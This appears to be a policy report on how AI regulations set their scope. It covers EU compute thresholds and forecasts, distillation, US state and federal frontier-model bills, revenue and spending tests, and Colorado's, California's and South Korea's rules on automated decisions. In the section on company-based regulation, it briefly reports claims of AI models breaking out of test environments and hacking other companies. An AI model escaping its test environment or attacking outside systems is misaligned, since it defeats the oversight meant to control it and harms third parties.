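| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

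The last column counts only the models released in that year, while the others are running totals, so it is comparable to the yearly increase in those totals. The median total above 10^25 rises by about 48 during 2028, while a threshold tied to the largest run would cover 15 new models. The fixed threshold would therefore cover about three times as many new models that year, and the gap would still be widening.

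Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals, but the model used data from those same years, which weakens the test. Their totals could be too low because their database contains only notable models, or too high because some of the models they count may never go on sale in the EU, where the Act would apply to them.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the total of about 34 that the forecast medians imply for that date. It could not rule out that another 22 were also above the threshold. Epoch had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 and no figure for eight, including OpenAI's o1. Six of the others were within 20% of the threshold. Epoch calculated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for one of these, Inflection-2.5, but counted it because it outperformed an earlier model that had used 10^25.

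There is less evidence for the later period. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the 32 that the forecast medians imply for the year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since August 2025, but the document does not give a count of models. Fewer models are subject to duties today than are above the threshold, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to nearly every model on Epoch's list.

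Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The central figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on Epoch's data, so their agreement means less than it appears to. Erben and colleagues published a forecast for 10^25 with error bars running from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates in 2025 and 2026, a range too wide to use for planning the size of an inspection team.

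### Three ways to update the threshold

Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can properly examine only a limited number. In 2025 they recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this threshold would cover about 17 new models in 2026, which is within the target, but 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. Regulators would need to replace the recommended number within about two years, so the method for updating it matters more than the number.

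One method is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Nobody then has to decide when to change it. But a company planning a model cannot be sure whether the model will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals train in the meantime. The leading companies would also gain some control over the rule, because a company could lift the threshold above all its other models by publicising one enormous run.

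Regulators would also have to decide what happens to models that fall below the threshold as it rises. If the compute used to train the largest models grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest model today will have used a tenth as much as the largest model about 18 months from now. If its developer's duties ended then, the developer would no longer have to assess the model's risks, even though people could still be using it and it would be just as capable as before. Applying the threshold only at release would avoid this, but the regulator would have a growing number of older models to supervise.

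A regulator can also review the threshold on fixed dates, say twice a year, after consulting companies and technical experts. It can then consider evidence that a formula would leave out, such as whether the models it has examined turned out to be harmless. Training compute roughly doubles every six months, so the regulator would have to allow for the next six months of growth when setting the number. Companies could time their training runs around the reviews.

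The remaining option is to have an expert body assess the threshold continuously. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this because the body's staff would learn the subject and could react to a sudden advance. However, this option also needs the most staff and gives companies the least warning. Their summary also recommends twice-yearly reviews. The two approaches are compatible if the same office monitors developments continuously and normally changes the threshold only on the review dates.

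None of these methods determines whether the threshold should go up or down. A law meant to examine the most advanced models needs a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, while a law meant to cover every model that can do certain dangerous things needs one that falls as developers learn to build such models with less compute. The choice also depends on society's defences, because a capability that was alarming when it first appeared may matter less once people have learned to protect themselves against it. Erben and colleagues raise the question but leave it to policymakers, which is reasonable because it is a choice about the law's purpose.

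### When ability rises without more training compute

According to Erben and colleagues, two developments could undermine a compute threshold even if regulators update it well. First, developers might keep reusing the same base model and improving it with further training that adds little compute. Second, training methods might become more efficient faster than training runs grow. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, which would also cover many older and weaker models unless the rule exempted them by date.

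A 2025 study found no sign that further training that uses little compute had broken the link between compute and ability, and it treated efficiency as the more pressing problem. Elsewhere, though, it said the link had weakened, and gave OpenAI's o1 as an example. Models like o1 work through a problem at length before answering. A developer can get better answers by letting such a model think for a hundred times as long, without changing its training compute.

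Longer reasoning may have had a limited effect on the threshold so far. Epoch AI believes that o1 and its successor o3 were built on models that were probably already above 10^25 FLOP, so longer reasoning made covered models stronger and did not lift uncovered ones past them. The risk is greater when another company improves the model. Under the European Commission's criterion, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so a company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to improve Llama and still not count as the provider of the result.

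Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, complicates the accounting of training compute. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the large model needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small one takes another 1.2 × 10^23. The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, even though much of the small model's ability comes from a training run well above the threshold.

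Regulators could add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, but that would put the small model in the upper tier, along with every trivial program distilled from the same source. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, with specific exclusions, and they warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design around it. Distilled models are usually weaker than the models they learn from, so for now distillation is mainly a problem if regulators want to cover every dangerous model and not just the most advanced ones.

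Gains in efficiency are harder to measure. Erben and colleagues cited V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as recent examples of developers reaching a given level of ability with less compute. They believed, though with a lot of uncertainty, that training runs were still growing faster than efficiency.

It is prohibitively expensive to test methods at the scale of the largest models, and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a regulator might learn of one only after developers had used it. Erben and colleagues asked whether regulators could set aside resources to run some of these tests themselves.

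If a new method cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of ten, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be as capable as one that previously took 5 × 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would then exempt the model's developer from the extra duties, even though the model is more capable than those that originally worried legislators.

### The precedent of computer export limits

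American export controls on computers had a similar history. The government restricted sales of powerful machines to countries such as China and Russia, and measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. From 1996, exporters could sell civilian buyers in those countries machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By early 2001 the limit was 85,000, and in January 2002 President Bush announced an increase to 190,000. The limit had risen 27-fold in six years, and AI training compute grows by the same factor in a little over two.

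MTOPS also described only single machines, a problem that raising the limit did not solve. GAO concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a more powerful one. In its 2002 report on the latest increase, GAO asked for a more thorough analysis to justify such changes. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point operations and weights them by type of processor.

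Linking computers together supplied computing power that MTOPS, the official measure, did not record, in roughly the same way that distillation and longer reasoning add capability that training compute does not record. The American experience suggests that a regulator can keep raising a threshold for years, because the need is obvious and the affected companies ask for it. Replacing the measure took longer, even though GAO had explained its flaws.

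### The Commission's position on 10^25

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to amend the number by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the number because they make smaller training runs more dangerous, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes large runs common.

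Raising the threshold would be easier to justify than deleting a use from Annex III, because Article 51 does not require the Commission to show that the models that fall below the new threshold are safe or that overall protection stays the same.

The Commission has considered changing the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that the Commission would brief national governments that September on plans to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent AI safety advocate, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law, which helps explain why the Omnibus did not change the number.

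LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, and the consolidated text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* say the Commission can adapt the threshold but announce no change. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, so an outdated threshold now has more serious consequences.

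Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and the figure for Claude was speculative. By these estimates, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from the other 23, including GPT-4.5 and both listed models from Mistral, the leading French developer. The Commission could still designate any of them individually, but it would have to justify each designation, whereas under the present threshold the provider has to argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

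## Thresholds based on revenue, users or the company

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would match the one already in American state laws. The states also use financial thresholds, because compute alone doesn't show whether a developer is a start-up or a multinational. California's legislators first added a threshold for training cost, then replaced it with one for the developer's revenue.

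### Four state laws and their numbers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act originally had a training-cost test, but amendments replaced it with California's revenue test.

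| Law | Training compute | Training cost | Revenue | Who can change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 operations | Above $100 million | No test | A state board and agency, by yearly regulation |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | No test | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
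| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 operations | No test | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | No test | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | The legislature |

As chips get cheaper, more models cross a compute threshold, but the cost test in SB 1047 would have let models of a given size drop out of the category. On chips that average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier hardware example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. If the rent fell below $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and no longer meet the cost test.

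An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the state's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation. In September 2025, before the bill passed, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power. The Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and advise the legislature.

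Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this review as the law's answer to "scope creep", since more models could cross the 10^26 threshold over time. The review is weaker than the provision it replaced, which would have let the Attorney General change the threshold without a vote. The department can only give advice, which changes nothing unless legislators act on it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited reach, provided that California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

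### What the $500 million test does

Under SB 53, anyone who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI. If a subsidiary of a supermarket chain with revenue above that threshold trained such a model, the subsidiary would be a large frontier developer even if the model had earned nothing.

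Only large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model and regularly report to the state on risks from models they use internally. Other frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish a basic report when they release a model, covering details such as its languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

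So the compute test stands in for danger, and the revenue test stands in for the ability to pay. The two can come apart.

Suppose a company with $40 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The company has no duties under any of the three enacted state laws, because revenue matters only after a developer passes the compute threshold. The EU would presume that the same model poses systemic risk. If the company then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so the company immediately becomes a large frontier developer.

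Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion from investors, earns $5 million a year and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $700 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model in full. Under SB 53, the start-up has only the lighter duties. It must publish the basic report only if it makes the model available to others. It must report critical incidents either way, but it doesn't have to publish a plan for preventing them.

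*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about federal legislation, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose next company, Safe Superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Few companies fit that description, but it is odd to treat those that do more lightly, since a $500 million revenue threshold is a poor measure of what a company can afford when it has several billion dollars in the bank.

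### Newsom's objection to size

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

There is decent evidence that small models, trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, can be dangerous. The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took one such model, built to design drugs, and reversed its scoring so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known agents.

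The usual reply is that setting a threshold for large models does not imply that small ones are safe. New and general abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, where nobody yet knows what to test for, and legislators can address known dangers in specialised models separately. The 2023 US executive order, for example, set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. SB 1047 had no such second threshold, so Newsom identified a real omission, but that was a reason to add to the bill, and his veto left large models uncovered as well.

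SB 53 did not correct the omission either. It kept the same compute threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue, so it depends on size even more than SB 1047 did. Newsom signed it anyway, most likely because its duties are much lighter. SB 1047 would have required comprehensive safety protocols before training began, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, so misclassifying a developer has smaller consequences.

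Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto. In the group's report, Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53's yearly review covers the definitions as a whole, so the department could recommend a different metric, but the legislature would still have to adopt it.

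### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws single out companies. They suggest a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development, using around $1 billion for illustration. A company above the threshold would have duties covering its whole business, regardless of which models it was training.

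Supporters of company-based thresholds argue partly that a model is a poor unit to regulate. Developers keep retraining models, combine several in one product and use one to train another, so it is often unclear where one model ends and another begins. Training compute also does not reflect improvements from longer reasoning. A company's total spending includes all this work and is harder to rearrange than a single training run.

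They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. Weak security can let a thief copy a model, and a developer can lose control of a model it has never released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a company's computing hardware, security and decision-making as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many contributors, so it is not independent support. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs made the case for federal rules by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. A law that applies only when a model is released would take effect too late to address such incidents.

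Bommasani and colleagues, however, considered general tests of company size mostly undesirable in AI because small organisations can build influential models. A spending test tailored to AI avoids some of that criticism. It would still miss a small company that matched the leaders using a cheaper method, or one that stole or distilled a leading model. It could also cover a company that spends billions on AI for a narrow purpose, such as driving cars, and poses none of the risks the law addresses.

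Combining the tests would limit these errors. A law could use a compute threshold to identify developers of advanced models and then put duties on the whole company. SB 53 already does some of this, because the framework it requires must cover security, internal governance and internal use. It lacks a spending test to go with its revenue test.

### How the federal proposals define what they cover

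The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, used such a combination. It set the same $500 million line for large frontier developers (Roll Call, 2026) and excluded frontier developers with less than $50 million in revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post. The start-up with the enormous model would therefore have had no duties. According to the post, almost no developers above the compute threshold fall between the two revenue lines.

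The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced on 23 July, removed that floor and added a spending test. Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers for the July version:

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and on critical incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
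| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The bill measures the money over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates. *Congress moves at tech pace* predicted that the top tier would contain roughly five companies.

The spending test closes most of the Ilya loophole, but apparently not all of it. A start-up that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act, though not in California. If it had earned only $15 million over those years, it would stay in the lowest tier, because according to the summary a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests. Dropping the $50 million revenue condition would close the gap. It is hard to see whom the condition protects, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is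 not a struggling small business.

The July bill also let a new official at the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but not lower them. The official could release ordinary models from the lowest tier as training runs grow, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and other members of Congress have proposed two more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.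 The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and have models tested before the companies use them internally.

The sponsors of these two newer bills describe their scope in general terms. Jacobs' office refers to "frontier artificial intelligence", and Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. That is enough for a press release, but a licensing law needs a much more exact boundary than a disclosure law like SB 53. A developer wrongly included under SB 53 writes some unnecessary documents, while one wrongly included under a licensing law can't release its product until an official approves it. If a licensing law wrongly leaves a developer out, that developer can release a dangerous model without approval.

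Hashim and colleagues report that, under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. These limits would apply to a company's research programme, not just to finished models. They would be difficult to apply one model at a time, which is a further argument for defining coverage by company.

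### Deciding case by case

The federal government has controlled the release of some models without any published category, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

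Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Officials who choose models one at a time don't need a stand-in such as compute or revenue, so in principle they can stop a dangerous small model and leave a harmless large one alone. They can also act within days of learning about a new ability, while California's department reports once a year.

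In Kaplow's terms, this is an extreme form of a standard, because developers learn what it covers only when officials apply it to them. A company planning its next model can't tell whether the model will need clearance, and its competitors can't tell whether they are getting the same treatment. Outsiders have no list they can use to check for favouritism or for models officials have overlooked.

The European Commission is more constrained when it designates individual models, because it has to use the criteria in Annex XIII and the provider can later ask it to reconsider. This makes designation slower, and it also means a developer can check its own model against the criteria before the Commission does.

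### Counting users

Some of those criteria concern how many people or businesses use a model. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. Annex XIII also lists the number of registered individual users but sets no threshold for it. Neither measure automatically puts a model in the systemic-risk tier.

A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes giving reach a larger role. It argues, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, that a model far from the most advanced can still cause large-scale harm if millions of people use it every day, for instance by repeating the same bias or false claim to them all. Under the proposal, providers would send the AI Office monthly figures for people who use a model directly, through a chatbot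 or a programming interface. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report.

Most companies already track these numbers, so complying with the proposal would cost them little. But according to the study, it would bring more providers under regulation, and regulators would need new expertise in harms such as misinformation. Users are also hard to count, because one person may use the same model through three different apps, and nobody can count the people who download an open model and run it on their own computers.

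Thresholds based on reach are most useful for harms that add up across many users, and nearly useless for a catastrophe that a single user could cause with a model's help, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Reach is also known too late to help choose which models a developer should test before release, and a model that a company uses only internally may never have outside users.

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the number to keep it at a tenth. The threshold therefore continues to represent the same share of the population, whereas 10^25 FLOP has never had a fixed meaning.

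Even so, ChatGPT was hard to classify. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months, more than two and a half times the threshold. The heavier duties start only when the Commission designates a service, and at that point it was still assessing the case. One difficulty is that the law covers platforms and search engines, while ChatGPT searches the web for some questions and answers others without searching. Officials have to decide which service the users belong to before they can compare the user count with the threshold.

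### Staying just below the line

Any size threshold gives companies a reason to stay under it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an unusually large number with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop above that.

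The economists used the size of this bulge to work out what the laws cost. A firm that stays at 49 employees gives up the profit from growing, so the duties must be more expensive if more firms stay there, or if those firms would otherwise have grown larger. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main model the total loss was 3.4% of French GDP, although that figure depends heavily on the assumption that wages are slow to fall.

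The study would be hard to repeat for AI because too few developers are near any threshold and most don't publish their training compute. The French result still helps in judging which AI thresholds might lead companies to behave the same way. A company is unlikely to turn away customers and hold its revenue at $499 million just to avoid publishing a safety framework. Splitting the business in two wouldn't get it under the threshold, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates together.

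Compute is easier to adjust. A developer plans a training run in advance and can stop at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26, with little loss of ability. It can also choose the lower of two honest estimates. The cost of SB 53's duties is small compared with a training run of $100 million or more, so few developers would stay under the threshold to avoid them. Developers would have much more reason to avoid a licence that could delay a release by months, and a regulator enforcing one should expect to find a cluster of models just below the threshold.

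## Laws narrowed before they were enforced: Colorado, California and South Korea

Thresholds for compute or revenue do little to regulate software that rejects tenants or job applicants, because such a program can be small, cheap and sold by a minor company. Colorado, California and South Korea regulate these programs by listing important decisions or sectors, much as Annex III does. In all three, officials or legislators cut back the rules or suspended the penalties before enforcement began.

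### Colorado's shorter list and looser test

Colorado's first AI law dealt with "consequential decisions" about people. The first draft of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined these as decisions affecting access to any of ten things, including jobs, housing, loans and criminal justice remedies. The version legislators passed in May 2024 listed eight, leaving out criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services. Legislators also limited government services to essential ones and dropped a separate set of duties for developers of general-purpose models.

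But lawmakers had loosened the test for how closely software must be connected to a decision. The first draft required the software's output to be "a key factor" in a person's decision. The final law required only that the output assist in making the decision and could change the result. A credit score that a loan officer reads along with twenty other documents may not be a key factor, but it does assist in the decision.

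The first draft also covered only systems developed and marketed, or substantially modified, for such decisions, while the law covered any system used for them. The draft excluded four kinds of minor task, nearly the same four as the EU's Article 6(3), and the law kept only two of those exclusions. The law therefore probably covered more hiring and lending software than the draft, despite its shorter list.

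Colorado officials disagreed about how much the state's AI law covered. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) records that the Judicial Department expected to need 7.6 more staff and $673,957 in the first year, mostly for probation services. The department had assumed that the law covered any work done by an electronic system instead of a person. The legislature's analysts assumed a narrower definition and concluded that no extra money was necessary. The analysts had the better reading, because the law applied only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which an electronic filing form does not do.

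### Three start dates

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026.

At a special session in August 2025, the law's sponsor, Senator Rodriguez, proposed a thirteen-page replacement, which Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* describes as the product of months of negotiation. Legislators could not agree on it, so they cut the bill down to one change, which moved the law's start to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025).

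*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a lawsuit led a federal court to temporarily block enforcement on 27 April 2026, before the new start date of 30 June. In May, Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. This appears to have left the old law on the books for six months after 30 June. However, only the state's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, could enforce it, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that he had said he would not do so that summer.

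Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to a bipartisan committee formed because of worries about overregulation. As examples of these worries, Goodwin cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's deal to delay its own high-risk duties. The EU deal cannot have prompted the committee, because it came only days before Polis signed the bill, but the proposal behind the deal had been public since November.

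### The old and new Colorado laws compared

The 2026 law covers "automated decision-making technology" used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This scope is narrower than the old one in some ways and wider in others.

| Part of the scope rule | 2024 law | 2026 law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services | Narrower |
| Jobs | Any employment opportunity | Only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship | Narrower |
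| Housing | Housing in general | Renting or buying a home in Colorado | Narrower |
| Connection to the decision | Output assists and could change the result | Output is more than a minimal factor and does affect the result | Narrower |
| Technology | Systems that infer how to produce outputs | Anything that computes an output from personal data for use in a decision about someone | Mostly wider |
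| People protected | Colorado residents | Also others whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is at stake | Wider |
| Banks and credit unions | Exempt if their regulators had equivalent rules | No such exemption | Wider |
| Health care | Exempt for certain recommendations that a provider must act on | Most duties don't apply to organisations under federal health privacy law, except as employers | Narrower |

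A landlord's scoring formula with fixed points for income and past evictions might have fallen outside the 2024 law because it infers nothing. The rewritten law covers it if the score affects who gets the flat, but its wording on jobs seems to exclude a delivery company that uses software to choose freelance couriers. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* notes that removing the exemptions for federally regulated businesses extends the law to many that had expected to remain exempt.

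The list of seven areas alone is a poor guide to what the law covers. Health care is still on it, but the exemption excludes most of what Colorado hospitals and doctors do with patients. Similarly, an insurer subject to the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms counts as complying, as it did under the 2024 law.

Colorado's legislators reduced the duties more than the category. The 2024 law required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments. Under the 2026 law, a company must tell people that it uses the technology, explain its role within 30 days of a bad outcome, and let them correct their data. It must also offer human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The 2026 law does not require anyone to check beforehand whether the software treats people, such as prospective tenants, fairly.

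The law's scope could still change, because the Attorney General may write rules clarifying "materially influence", including presumptions about when it applies. Byte Back (2026) reports that the first draft, published on 11 August, proposed detailed standards. A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that parts of it went beyond the statute and asked for a narrower presumption. A broad presumption could restore some of the coverage that legislators removed when they replaced "assists".

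### California changes "facilitate" to "replace"

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes rules under the state's privacy law, also regulates automated decision-making technology. Its earlier draft covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, a phrase that also appears in Colorado's first draft. The agency later dropped "facilitate", but the change was easy to miss because Baker McKenzie's account of the final vote still had the word next to "replace".

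Under the final definition, the technology must replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

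The agency made this change in May 2025, after broad criticism of the earlier draft. Governor Newsom had urged it to be careful not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency also dropped behavioural advertising as a covered use, so profiling someone for that purpose no longer requires a risk assessment or triggers the duties on automated decisions by itself. The board adopted the rules unanimously, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 23 September 2025.

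Hooper Lundy's *California* (2025) notes that the final rules still expand what businesses have to do. The rules are narrower than the draft, but they impose duties that businesses did not previously have under the state's privacy rules.

### How much the verb matters

The table below applies four versions of the test to a program that helps a recruiter choose whom to interview. In the middle case, the recruiter reads the whole application and can depart from the ranking.

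| Test | Recruiter follows the ranking without reading applications | Recruiter weighs the ranking with everything else | Program only summarises each CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Key factor" (Colorado, first draft) | Covered | Covered only if the ranking is a key factor | Probably not covered |
| "Assists" (Colorado, 2024) | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado, 2026) | Covered | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome | Not covered |
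| "Replace" (California, final) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All four tests cover the worst case, in which nobody checks the program's work. They differ on the middle case, which is probably how most employers would describe their own practice. New York City's hiring law depends on similar wording.

Under California's test, a business can avoid the duties by having a competent person review each case, as the National Law Review points out. This is an advantage of the test, because a genuine review itself protects applicants. Reviewing 1,000 applicants at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, which some employers may find cheaper than complying with the duties.

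A recruiter who approves every suggestion could claim to have considered the other information, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Partial review is also hard to classify. If the program ranks 1,000 people and the recruiter carefully reads only the top 50, the better reading is that the software rejected the other 950 without human involvement, so the rules apply. But the employer could argue that it made only one decision, about whom to interview, and that a person made it.

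The same reviewer therefore has a different legal effect in each place. In California, a genuine review takes the software out of the category. In Colorado, the software usually stays in the category, and a rejected applicant can ask for a review. In the EU, human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider can't use it to avoid the category.

Colorado and California will both begin applying their rules on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes their thresholds as "vastly different". An employer could use the same ranking program under the same supervision in both states and owe duties only to applicants in Colorado.

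### South Korea's decree and grace period

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The legislature left much of the act's scope to a decree, which has ministerial notices and guidelines under it. Officials can usually revise any of these without a new act, so the scope can change more easily than in Colorado, where the statute lists the covered areas.

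The Act regulates "high-performance" and "high-impact" AI separately, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system can fall into both categories. High-performance status depends mainly on compute. Baker Botts describes a draft notice that generally set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure used in the American state laws, and added other risk criteria.

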